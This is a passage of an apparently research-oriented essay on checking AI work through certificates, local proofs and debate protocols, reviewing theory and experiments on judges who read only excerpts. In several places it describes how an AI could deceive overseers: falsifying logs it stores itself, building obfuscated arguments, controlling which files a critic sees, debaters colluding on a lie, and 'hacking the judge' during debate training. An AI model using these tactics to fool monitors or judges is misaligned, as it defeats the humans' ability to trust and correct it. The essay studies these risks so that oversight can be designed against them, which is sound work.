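An overseer could use such a fingerprint to let an AI agent store its own logs. The overseer could later check whether the agent had returned the original record, but not whether the record was truthful when the agent wrote it. The number r has to stay secret, because an agent that knew it could look for a false list with the same total. A cryptographic hash needs no secret, but it is secure only if the agent can't compute a second record with the same hash.

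The table compares what these methods demand.

| Method | What the prover must do | What the reader must do |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Label every piece | Check every piece against its neighbours |
| Interactive proof | Commit to its labels, then answer random challenges | Check every piece and keep the challenges unpredictable |
| Probabilistically checkable proof | Encode the entire proof and fix the text in advance | Know the full statement and read a few random places |
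| Streaming interactive proof | Keep the data and resend it on request | Read everything once and keep a secret fingerprint |

### Certificates in the oversight of AI systems

The following tools closely resemble certificates, though calling them that is an interpretation. In a proof assistant such as Lean, every step of a formal proof specifies the rule and the earlier results it uses, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. A theorem can use only results that the kernel has already accepted. This is another form of the numbered-steps rule, and it rules out circular arguments. When Anthropic's model produced its faster algorithm for 3-SAT with a proof in Lean, readers could know that the theorem was true without reading the proof, as long as they understood the statement and its definitions and trusted the kernel and its axioms.

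Typed interfaces similarly let reviewers check ordinary software piece by piece. For example, a function might divide by a number its caller supplies. If the interface declares that the number is never zero, one reviewer can check the function on that assumption, and each caller's reviewer can check that the caller supplies a nonzero number. The declaration is a label, and if it were false, a reviewer would object to at least one call, provided that reviewers check every call.

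Dependency records list what each piece of a project uses. Reviewers can use them to check for circular dependencies or forbidden packages without reading the code, but only if the records are complete. Some build systems enforce completeness by giving each piece access only to the files it has declared, so the build fails if a piece needs any other file. Without such a safeguard, an author could supply records that pass every check but don't match the real program.

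A certificate also proves only its formal statement. Suppose the overseer asks for proof that a function always returns a list in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the same entries as the input. For goals such as writing a fair summary or giving honest advice, nobody has a formal statement that captures the whole requirement. An overseer can still ask for certificates of narrower properties, for example that every quotation in the summary appears in the source.

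Someone also has to produce the labels. This suits oversight, since an AI system can do the hard work of finding a proof while the overseer only checks it. But the overseer still has to write the specification, or at least read it carefully, and an error there can make the entire proof worthless. Some good work will have no practical certificate, so an overseer who insists on one will have to reject it.

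Sometimes the prover can avoid this by choosing work that is easier to check. Göös and Suomela give the example of a vertex cover, a set of nodes that touches every link, which must be at most twice as large as necessary. Without labels, nodes can't locally confirm that an arbitrary cover meets this size limit. But if each node has a limited number of neighbours, a local algorithm can always produce a cover that does. If the prover uses that algorithm, each node can rerun it on its own surroundings and compare the results, without labels. An overseer could similarly require an AI system to follow a design that reviewers know how to check, even if this rules out other equally safe designs.

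## Can a judge decide a debate from a few excerpts?

A certificate comes from one untrusted party. A debate adds an opponent who looks for faults, and a judge who reads only the places the two sides point to.

Suppose a critic knows that the 1,000-step argument is circular and may show the judge any 21 of its steps. Those steps cannot prove that it is circular, because at least two neighbouring steps will always be left unread, and rewriting those two could make the argument sound without changing anything the judge has read. A judge who accepted the quoted steps as proof would therefore also reject some sound arguments. Even quoting 499 steps would leave two neighbours unread. To do better, the critic has to make a claim about the steps the judge never reads, and the other side has to be able to challenge it.

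### Halving the disputed chain

The critic claims that moving repeatedly from each step to the one it rests on leads from step 1 back to step 1 after 1,000 links. It also names the midpoint of this chain, step 501, which divides the claim into 500 links from step 1 to step 501 and 500 links from step 501 back to step 1. The defender must pick one half to dispute. The critic then names the midpoint of that half, the defender picks again, and so on. After ten rounds only one link is left, and the judge opens the step where it starts to check whether that step rests on the one the critic named.

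If the argument is circular, an honest critic names a true midpoint in every round, so both halves of the claim are true and the last link exists whichever halves the defender disputes. If the argument is sound, no chain leads from a step back to itself, so the critic's first claim is false. Whatever midpoint the critic names, at least one half must also be false, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. An honest defender disputes a false half each time, so the debate ends at a link that doesn't exist. The honest side can win in both cases, and the judge doesn't need to know beforehand which side is honest.

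The judge might decide against the circular argument after opening step 700 and finding that it rests on step 699, as the critic said. This excerpt would prove nothing by itself, because the same excerpt occurs in sound chains. It counts against the argument only because the defender could have taken the debate to any of the 1,000 links and still ended at one that the critic had described correctly. The verdict therefore depends on how well the defender searched. If the defender of a sound argument disputes a true half by mistake, a dishonest critic can win.

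A million steps would take 20 rounds instead of 10. The judge still reads only one step, although the debaters may have to read the entire work.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. One debater, Alice, states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half whose count is wrong. They keep splitting the half he picks until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, this takes about n rounds.

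The method also works for the outcome of a long simulation, provided that the simulation involves no randomness. If each step is partly random, Alice could choose random events that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely unlikely outcome, and checking any single step would not expose her.

### A disprover and many local judges

Debate has a counterpart in distributed computing. Feuilloley, Fraigniaud and Hirvonen (2016), in *A Hierarchy of Local Decision*, let a prover and a disprover take turns writing labels on the nodes of a network, using on the order of log n bits per node in each turn. Every node then judges its own view, and the network passes only if all nodes accept. With three turns, a property L is decidable in this way if

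(G, x) ∈ L ⇔ ∃ℓ₁ ∀ℓ₂ ∃ℓ₃ : every node accepts.

In words, the prover can write first labels such that, whatever the disprover writes next, the prover has a reply that satisfies every node. An ordinary certificate is the one-turn version.

The benefit is easiest to see when the prover has to show that a network cannot be coloured with three colours, which takes very long labels in a certificate. When there is a disprover, it proposes a colouring first. If no valid colouring exists, the proposal gives two neighbours the same colour, and the prover writes labels for a spanning tree rooted at one of them. All nodes check the tree, and the root checks that it has a neighbour of the same colour. If a valid colouring exists, the disprover proposes it, and the prover cannot point to two neighbours with the same colour.

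The same two turns establish that a spanning tree has minimum weight. The disprover proposes a lighter tree, with labels that give running totals of its weight. If the original tree has minimum weight, these labels must contain an error, and the prover directs the nodes to it. This works if the weights are at most polynomial in n. It also works for the travelling salesman problem, where the nodes must confirm that a given round trip is the shortest.

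Checking symmetry takes three turns. The prover first tells each node where the claimed rearrangement would move it. The disprover replies by naming up to four nodes that show the rearrangement is invalid, such as two linked nodes whose new positions are not linked. The prover then points to an error in that reply. Kol and colleagues also reduced the labels for symmetry to about log n bits, but their nodes had to toss coins, which the disprover makes unnecessary here.

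| What the prover must show | Bits per node with a certificate | Bits per node with a disprover | Order of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen links form the cheapest spanning tree | About log² n | About log n | Disprover, prover |
| No colouring with three colours exists | At least about n²/log n | About log n | Disprover, prover |
| The network is symmetric | About n² | About log n | Prover, disprover, prover |

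For a network of 1,000 nodes, ignoring constant factors, the labels for symmetry shrink from a million bits per node to ten.

Once the prover has had a turn, letting the disprover move last adds no power, because each node can try every label the disprover might write within its view and reject if any of them would make it reject.

Feuilloley and colleagues prove by counting that some properties cannot be decided with any fixed number of turns. If each node on a path of n nodes holds a 0 or a 1, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible properties. With short labels and a fixed radius, the number of rules the nodes could follow is only about 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. For large n, there are far more properties than rules. The argument applies as long as the labels grow more slowly than n. Feuilloley and colleagues leave open whether three turns can ever achieve more than two.

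Interpreted as a form of oversight, this method would still need a reviewer for every piece. But in each example, the prover's last labels lead to a single node where the fault lies. One judge might therefore be enough if the debaters can tell the judge where to look.

### Debate as a way to supervise AI systems

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system learns to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question.

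Their main theorem is about an idealised version in which the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. Such a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A judge who only checks one party's answer can decide only problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof.

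They also discuss a judge who can't take in the whole debate. In one example, Alice says that a particular lemma contains the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long. The debate then narrows to a single inference that the judge can check. Because Alice said the mistake was the first, she can't reject one statement after another when her objections fail. A critic of the circular argument couldn't point to a first mistake, since none of its inferences is wrong, and has to make a claim about a whole chain of steps, as in the halving debate.

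A debate of 100 statements could have a judge who understands only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory, such a judge can still decide any problem in PSPACE, much as an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and then counting the score. Irving and colleagues warn that people may judge less well when they consider so few statements at a time.

### How much the judge has to read

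The 2018 theorem limits how long the judge may compute, but doesn't establish how little the judge can read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question, which is the least number of bits of input and transcript that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. The length of the transcript doesn't count toward this number, and the judge can use each bit to choose where to look next. The honest side must be able to force the right verdict whatever its opponent does.

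The main technique is cross-examination. It uses a circuit that answers the question, built from gates that each compute one bit from two others. Alice argues that the answer is no and writes down the output of every gate. Bob tries to name a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, then checks that gate's output against its two inputs. Bob also wins if he names the final gate and Alice has written "yes" there. If the answer is no, Alice can write the true values and Bob can't win. If the answer is yes, Alice must either make an error at some gate or end with a "yes", so Bob can win by naming that gate.

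If the circuit has s gates, Bob needs log₂ s bits to name one, and the judge reads three more. Therefore

debate query complexity ≤ log₂ s + 3.

For a million gates, that is 23 bits.

For example, suppose the question is whether an odd number of a million pieces are marked. A circuit can answer this with 999,999 gates, so a judge needs to read at most 23 bits. In any debate that settles the question, the judge must be able to read at least 20. Each bit has two possible values, and each value can send the judge to a different place next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits can look in at most 2^ℓ − 1 places across all possible runs. Those places must include all million marks, since changing any one of them changes the answer. In general, if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must be able to read at least log₂ n bits. Randomness hardly helps, because a judge who may be wrong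 a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3.

Naming one of a million places also takes about 20 bits, so the judge reads little more than an address while the debaters do the searching.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the length of the input. To show that this many bits are enough for every question in the class, they start with a debate whose judge would read the whole transcript. Alice then writes out the computation this judge would perform, Bob names one faulty step, and the real judge checks only that step.

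They estimate that a judge would need about 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is, but this leaves out a constant factor. If the original judge's computation needs n³ gates, their bound for a million-bit input is 63 bits. That is still very little, but people rarely read single bits. Checking one step of a real program may mean reading a function and its documentation, so the result is a better guide to how many places a judge must check than to how long each check takes.

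Nobody is likely to prove soon that some NP problem requires the judge to read many more bits than the minimum. A problem that required even log₂ n + 6 bits would also need circuits with at least 8n gates, and the best comparable lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n.

An older theorem, from *Probabilistic Debate Systems* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995), shows that a judge can read even less of the debate itself. Every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-length debate between two sides that a judge can decide, with a small chance of error, by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits of it. This is the debate counterpart of the theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs. It doesn't contradict the log₂ n bound, because it limits only how much of the debate the judge reads and lets the judge read the whole question, whereas debate query complexity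 counts the bits read from both.

The encoding doesn't have to make the debate much longer. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* gives a version whose length is nearly proportional to the size of the circuit that defines an ordinary debate on the same problem. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz note in *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates* (2012) that the theorem of Condon and colleagues still holds if the side arguing for "no" chooses its messages at random.

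### What the judge must be able to rely on

These results assume that the judge can go straight to any chosen place in the debate. Demirci and Say (2012), in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, consider a judge with a small, fixed memory who must read the debate from beginning to end. If this judge uses no randomness and both sides see all the messages, the judge can decide only what a machine with a small, fixed memory could decide without the debate, such as whether a number of marks is odd.

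The judge must also be able to read the true work. At the end of the halving debate, the judge opens one step to see what it relies on. If the debaters supplied the text of that step, the defender could delete the citation and the critic could insert one. The judge would then have two conflicting versions and no way to choose between them, so the earlier rounds would be worthless. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the judge never sees the coin.

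For the same reason, a log that an AI agent wrote itself is a poor basis for a debate about what the agent did. An overseer should get a record from an independent source and store it before the debate starts.

Selective quotation does little harm if the opponent can quote the rest, but it becomes dangerous when one side decides which excerpts the other may use. Suppose an AI system defends its own code and also chooses which files the critic can open. The critic may never find the faulty file, and the judge may mistake the critic's silence for evidence that the code is good. If both debaters could gain from the same outcome, they could also both stay silent or agree on a lie, so Irving and colleagues make one side's gain the other side's loss.

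At least one side must be honest and able to find the flaw. Irving and colleagues suggest training a single model to play both sides, so that neither is much stronger than the other.

The disputed claim must also break into steps that the judge can check. A chain of 1,000 links splits exactly into two chains of 500, but the claim that a summary is fair doesn't split this way, because every sentence may be accurate while the selection as a whole misleads. Irving and colleagues note that debate follows one line of evidence, whereas many judgements combine several. A debater can state a total for all of them and let the opponent challenge any part. This works well if the parts simply add up, but may not otherwise.

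Finally, the judge has to be right about the step where the debate ends. A judge who is right about 99% of randomly chosen steps may do much worse in a debate, because a dishonest debater will try to steer the debate towards the other 1%.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges and found a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the error either. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

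A simple example is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography, has smaller factors. The honest debater can show that it does with a fast test that doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smallest factor into two ranges and claims that neither contains it. One of those claims is false. If the honest debater could always identify the false claim, they could keep halving the range until they found the factor, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers. If they have to guess, their chance of reaching the false claim after ten rounds of halving is only 1 in 1,024.

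Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge might notice that the two arguments look very different. They found more natural examples in debates about physics problems, and they describe a general recipe for making them. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the procedure. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, ten of them will all be true only about once in 1,024 attempts. The debater therefore almost always gets some false premises that help its case, and it doesn't need to know which ones are false.

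A judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on many claims. A dishonest critic can always say that an honest argument probably has a flaw somewhere. Two of the honest physics arguments already had about 30 claims each when Barnes and Christiano had written out less than half of each argument. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. If 30 independent claims must all be true, a probability of 99% for each gives 74% for the conclusion, while 96% gives 29%, so the judge would have to reliably tell 99% from 96%.

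Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw in it if its conclusion were false. The argument must be either small enough to search or so robust that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. A debate about an obfuscated argument is therefore not much better than a spot check.

This problem doesn't affect the debate about the circular argument, because a defender who can read the whole work can trace the links and quickly find which half of the critic's claim is false. It also doesn't affect cross-examination if Alice writes out every gate, since Bob can recheck them one at a time. The problem arises when the debaters argue about a computation or chain of reasoning too long for anyone to write out.

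One response is to require the debaters to write out the entire argument in a form that a person could judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which takes this approach, the honest side can win even if its computing time is limited. But for a large code change, the debaters would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

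### Betting on where the flaw lies

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. A prover answers the question and divides its argument into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

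Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. If the prover picks a subclaim at random, it will be true 90% of the time, so the prover can't expect to gain by betting against the estimate. The prover also gets a larger reward at the start if the estimator's first probability favours its answer. If the answer is wrong and the estimator gives it a low probability, the prover gets little at the start and can't make up for it later, so an obfuscated argument no longer helps.

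The paper proves that some estimator can hold any dishonest prover to a low average reward while using a limited multiple of the prover's computing effort. The bound on that multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For eight subclaims, this factor is about 17 million, so the guarantee is practical only if each claim divides into very few subclaims.

For an honest prover to win, its argument must also be stable. Suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if these errors can shift the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. Without this condition, a dishonest estimator could slightly lower its probability for every subclaim. The penalty for each error would be small, but together the errors could make the conclusion seem improbable.

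The paper gives the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. With 600 studies, 400 are favourable, and a critic would have to overturn 100 of them to remove the majority. If the critic picks those 100 at random, each favourable study has a one in four chance of being picked. An error of 1/4 per study can therefore change the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 4. A proof in which all 1,000 steps must be correct is far more fragile. The estimator can treat exactly one step as wrong, with each step equally likely to be the one, so an error of 1/1,000 per step can be enough to overturn the conclusion, and ρ is 1,000.

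An honest prover is guaranteed a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds, and the largest possible reward in the final round is 1. Dividing the proof into halves makes each division more stable, with ρ = 2, but takes ten rounds, so the guaranteed reward is only 1/2,048. Training on a reward that small would take a very large number of debates. For long chains of reasoning, this is hardly better than looking for the flaw at random.

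An unstable argument doesn't make the protocol unsafe. A competent estimator can still beat a wrong argument, but a correct argument may lose too, so the overseer would have to do without some good work. The guarantee covers only the average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability in July 2026, after three new co-authors found an error in the main theorem. The corrected version limits errors in each subclaim's overall probability, whereas the original used probabilities conditional on other subclaims.

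They suggest that an overseer might treat the two kinds of argument differently. Debaters could provide machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover–estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

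## What happened when people and models judged from excerpts?

Most experiments on debate have used simpler rules than these protocols. Two debaters read a story that the judge hasn't read. Each defends a different answer to a question about it and may quote short passages, and then the judge picks an answer. The questions usually come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about texts of about 5,000 tokens, most of which are science fiction. A question counts as hard if most people get it wrong when they have 45 seconds to search the text but right when they have unlimited time.

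### Debates about stories

The earliest of these studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), let 194 crowd workers look at the story, but only for 90 seconds. In one condition they had only the story. In another they also saw snippets that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and a third added a written argument for each answer. The snippets raised accuracy by several percentage points, but the arguments didn't raise it further.

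The same group then added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges, chosen for their performance in a pilot, had five minutes for each judgment. They answered 75% of questions correctly without arguments and 72% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

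Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the whole story from judges. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from a university debating team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop, and the software highlighted every verbatim quotation. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human debaters and consultants, judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies. With GPT-4 in those roles, the figures were 78% and 80%.

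Language models did better as debaters in the next study. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument. A model that hadn't read the story chose the most persuasive version. A program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitals. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without any help. Language-model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 48% without help. Guessing would give 50%.

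| Study | Judges | Access to the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Crowd workers | 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% with snippets only, 63–70% with neither |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Selected freelancers | 5 minutes | 72% | 75% with snippets only |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | None | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
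| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | None | 78% | 80% with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | People | None | 88% | 78% with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | None | 76% | 54% with one adviser |

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the test with language models as judges on QuALITY and two other tasks with a hidden text. Debate again beat consultancy, and every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering without the text. But all the judges did best when they read the text themselves. Khan and colleagues found the same, and in their test a model that read the story scored 92.5%. Excerpts are therefore a poor substitute for the full text when it fits in the judge's context window.

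### Why the early studies found no benefit

Much of the change comes from what each study compared debate with. In the two early studies, every judge could consult the story, and the main comparison gave judges the snippets with or without the arguments, so it measured only what the arguments added. In the later studies, all of the judges' evidence came from the debaters, so debate could help just by showing them the right passages.

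Seen this way, the results mostly agree. Snippets helped the crowd workers too. Khan and colleagues also gave some language-model judges only the debaters' quotations, and these judges were more accurate than those that saw both quotations and arguments. Judges that saw only arguments did worse. The benefit seems to come largely from having two opposed people or models search the text for evidence.

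Extra rounds don't explain the change. Khan and colleagues' language-model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from cutting three rounds to one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found judges equally accurate with one round and two. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges can often settle a QuALITY question from the opening statements, so pointing out flaws in an opponent's answer may not help on this task. With human debaters, stopping early did hurt accuracy. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

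Quotation checks don't explain it either, because the writers in the early studies took their snippets directly from the story. The checks are still essential when the text is hidden, because a debater could otherwise invent a different plot, as Khan and colleagues point out.

GPT-4 debaters gave no benefit in 2023 but GPT-4-Turbo debaters did in 2024, probably because GPT-4 was a weaker debater. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also less convincing than people when arguing for a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer as a lone adviser, compared with 60% when a person did, which made consultancy look safer than it was. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them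 less accurate.

Consultancy is also an easy comparison to beat, because the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose its answer, and it chose correctly 88% of the time on the tasks with a hidden text. Judges were then more accurate with the adviser than with a debate in which one side had made the same choice. Debate did much better when that choice was wrong, which is the case that matters most to an overseer worried about deception.

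Judges may get most of the benefit of debate just from hearing both sides. The 2024 study of self-play also tested two advisers who each defended a different answer without replying to the other. On harder questions, judges were right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. On easier questions, judges did as well with two advisers as with a debate.

### Where the experiments stand now

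*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still hides the text from the judge, who sees only the transcript of a debate about a QuALITY passage. Several newer experiments instead let the judge see everything but make the judge weaker than the debaters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the central difficulty as imitating the gap between people and superhuman AI. Hiding a text is one way to imitate that gap, and using a weaker judge is another.

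*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker models as judges of stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. The judge saw the problem and the whole answer. In three of five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and when the judge checked its objections instead of repeating them. One critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

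Elasky and colleagues' judges could test a critic's counterexample against the full program. A judge who sees only a few quotations can check those, but has to take the rest on trust or rely on the opponent to object.

Human judges and model judges may also differ. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), non-expert people and a range of language models judged debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate helped the people correct their judgments but didn't help the weaker models. A good result with human judges therefore doesn't guarantee that a cheap automated judge would do as well.

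*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) sorted 242 written explanations that human judges gave for their verdicts. In 46 of them, the judge looked for clues that weren't in the story, and in 38, the judge relied on a character's suspicious manner or conduct. These habits could do more harm when a judge sees only fragments and has more gaps to fill, though the explanations don't test that.

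Training the debaters makes the judge's task harder still. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports this benefit for a model trained under a weaker judge, but warns that "hacking the judge is the default outcome" of training with debate unless developers restrict the debaters. Most of the QuALITY studies only prompted models to debate, so they don't show how well judges would do against debaters trained for a long time to win.

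Models can now find their own excerpts. The agent in *You don't need long context* (2026) reads long documents through a window of at most 8,000 characters, and it is instructed to search for relevant names and phrases and read only the text around them. Four such windows would cover an average story from Michael and colleagues' study. Searching this way suits questions whose answer lies near a distinctive word, but it is less useful for finding omissions or patterns with no keyword. An adversarial debater could help more in those cases.

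### Ought's tests of work in small pieces

In one of Ought's experiments on factored cognition, programmers took turns on a shared task, each working for only minutes. A newcomer could read the code, but could learn the reasons behind it only if somebody had written them down. The experiment therefore tests how much useful information fits into notes, and provides little evidence about what a reviewer with limited context can detect. Programming is also a favourable case, because anyone can run the code to see whether it works.

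Another of Ought's experiments came much closer to local decision. Ought divided arguments about film reviews into steps and showed each participant one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants exposed some invalid arguments by spotting an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even though the arguments had at most five steps.

If one objection is enough to reject an argument, reviewers who each wrongly object to 10% of sound steps would reject a sound five-step argument 41% of the time. Errors on single steps can therefore be a serious problem even where no theorem about distance applies.

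### One passage or the whole text

The QuALITY studies show that a judge can often answer correctly after seeing very little of the story. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the quotations covered 3.5% of the story on average, or about 970 characters. But most of the questions probably didn't depend on the other 96.5%, in which case the result isn't strong evidence about small windows.

Pang and colleagues asked readers how much of the text each question required. For hard questions, 19% of the ratings were for a sentence or two, 55% for a long paragraph or two, and 26% for at least a third of the text. Agreement between readers was only slightly above chance, so these figures are rough. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark that reuses some of the questions, also found that extracted paragraphs were enough to answer most of them.

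Average accuracy could therefore hide a complete failure on questions about the whole text. Michael and colleagues left out questions that needed only a sentence or two. In about 32% of the remaining ratings for hard questions, raters judged that the question needed at least a third of the text. Suppose judges answered the other 68% correctly and guessed on these, getting half right. They would score 68% + 16% = 84%, which is the accuracy that Michael and colleagues measured. Judges surely made some mistakes on the questions that needed less of the text, so they probably did better than guessing on the rest, but we can't tell this from the average alone.

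Khan and colleagues analyzed the debates that human judges got wrong. In 67% of them, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 26%, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations at all. Combining several judgments of the same question raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, so excerpts were enough to settle nearly all of the questions. This is encouraging for debate on such questions, but it suggests that the set contained few questions that excerpts can't settle.

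In tests on whole novels, models did worse on claims that required reasoning about the whole book than on claims they could check against a single sentence. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) gives models an entire book and pairs of claims about it, one true and one false. A model earns credit only if it judges both correctly, so guessing would score 25%. Leading models of the time scored 59.8% when the evidence was in a single sentence, 47.6% when it was in a longer passage and 41.6% when the claims required reasoning about the whole book. The margin over guessing was about half as large for whole-book claims as for single-sentence claims.

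Those models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. The models had the full book, so hidden text did not cause the drop. A judge with excerpts would also find it hard to combine evidence, and would have less evidence to combine. The type of book mattered almost as much as the type of question, with scores of 56.4% for historical fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same texts for both kinds of question.

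Some questions about the whole text are still easy to settle in a debate. *L-Eval* added questions such as who speaks the longest dialogue. A lone reader would have to check every speech, but a debater can quote one and challenge the opponent to find a longer one, so two quotations may settle it. The number of words in the story is harder to settle, because no single passage can refute a wrong total. Debaters would have to split the total into parts and narrow the dispute, as in the halving debate. They had little reason or opportunity to do this in the three-round debates about stories.

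### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test whether debate from excerpts works for properties of a whole text by keeping the judges, debaters and story length the same and varying only the number of passages needed for the answer.

For example, a story could follow a ring that two sisters share. The judge knows who has it at the start and that it can change hands only at a festival. Whether it does so at each festival depends on a coin toss made when the story is written. The question is who has the ring at the end. With one festival, a single passage settles the matter. With 32, the judge needs to know what happened at all of them, because changing any one would reverse the answer. The researchers could write versions with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 festivals and test each in four ways:

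- The judge reads the whole story. This measures how much harder it is to combine more passages when nothing is hidden.
- The judge sees four verified quotations, each about one festival, and no arguments. Accuracy should fall to 50% as soon as there are more than four festivals.
- Two debaters argue for three rounds, with the same four quotations in total. This is close to the existing studies.
- The debaters hold a halving debate about how many times the ring changed hands. With 32 festivals this takes five rounds and one quotation, and accuracy should stay high if the honest debater counts correctly.

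The theory predicts the second and fourth results, at least for competent participants. Nobody knows whether ordinary debate would behave more like the quotations alone or the halving debate. If accuracy fell towards 50% as the number of festivals grew, the QuALITY results would not carry over to properties spread across a whole text. If accuracy stayed high, debaters would have found a way to make claims about unread passages that judges could rightly trust.

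A study needs about 250 judgments per condition to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing 85% accuracy from 75%. Testing six versions in four ways makes 24 conditions, which would need about 6,000 judgments, slightly fewer than the 6,476 that Khan and colleagues collected from people. The researchers would also have to train the debaters, or at least give them practice, since they might otherwise fail only because they hadn't thought of dividing up the count.
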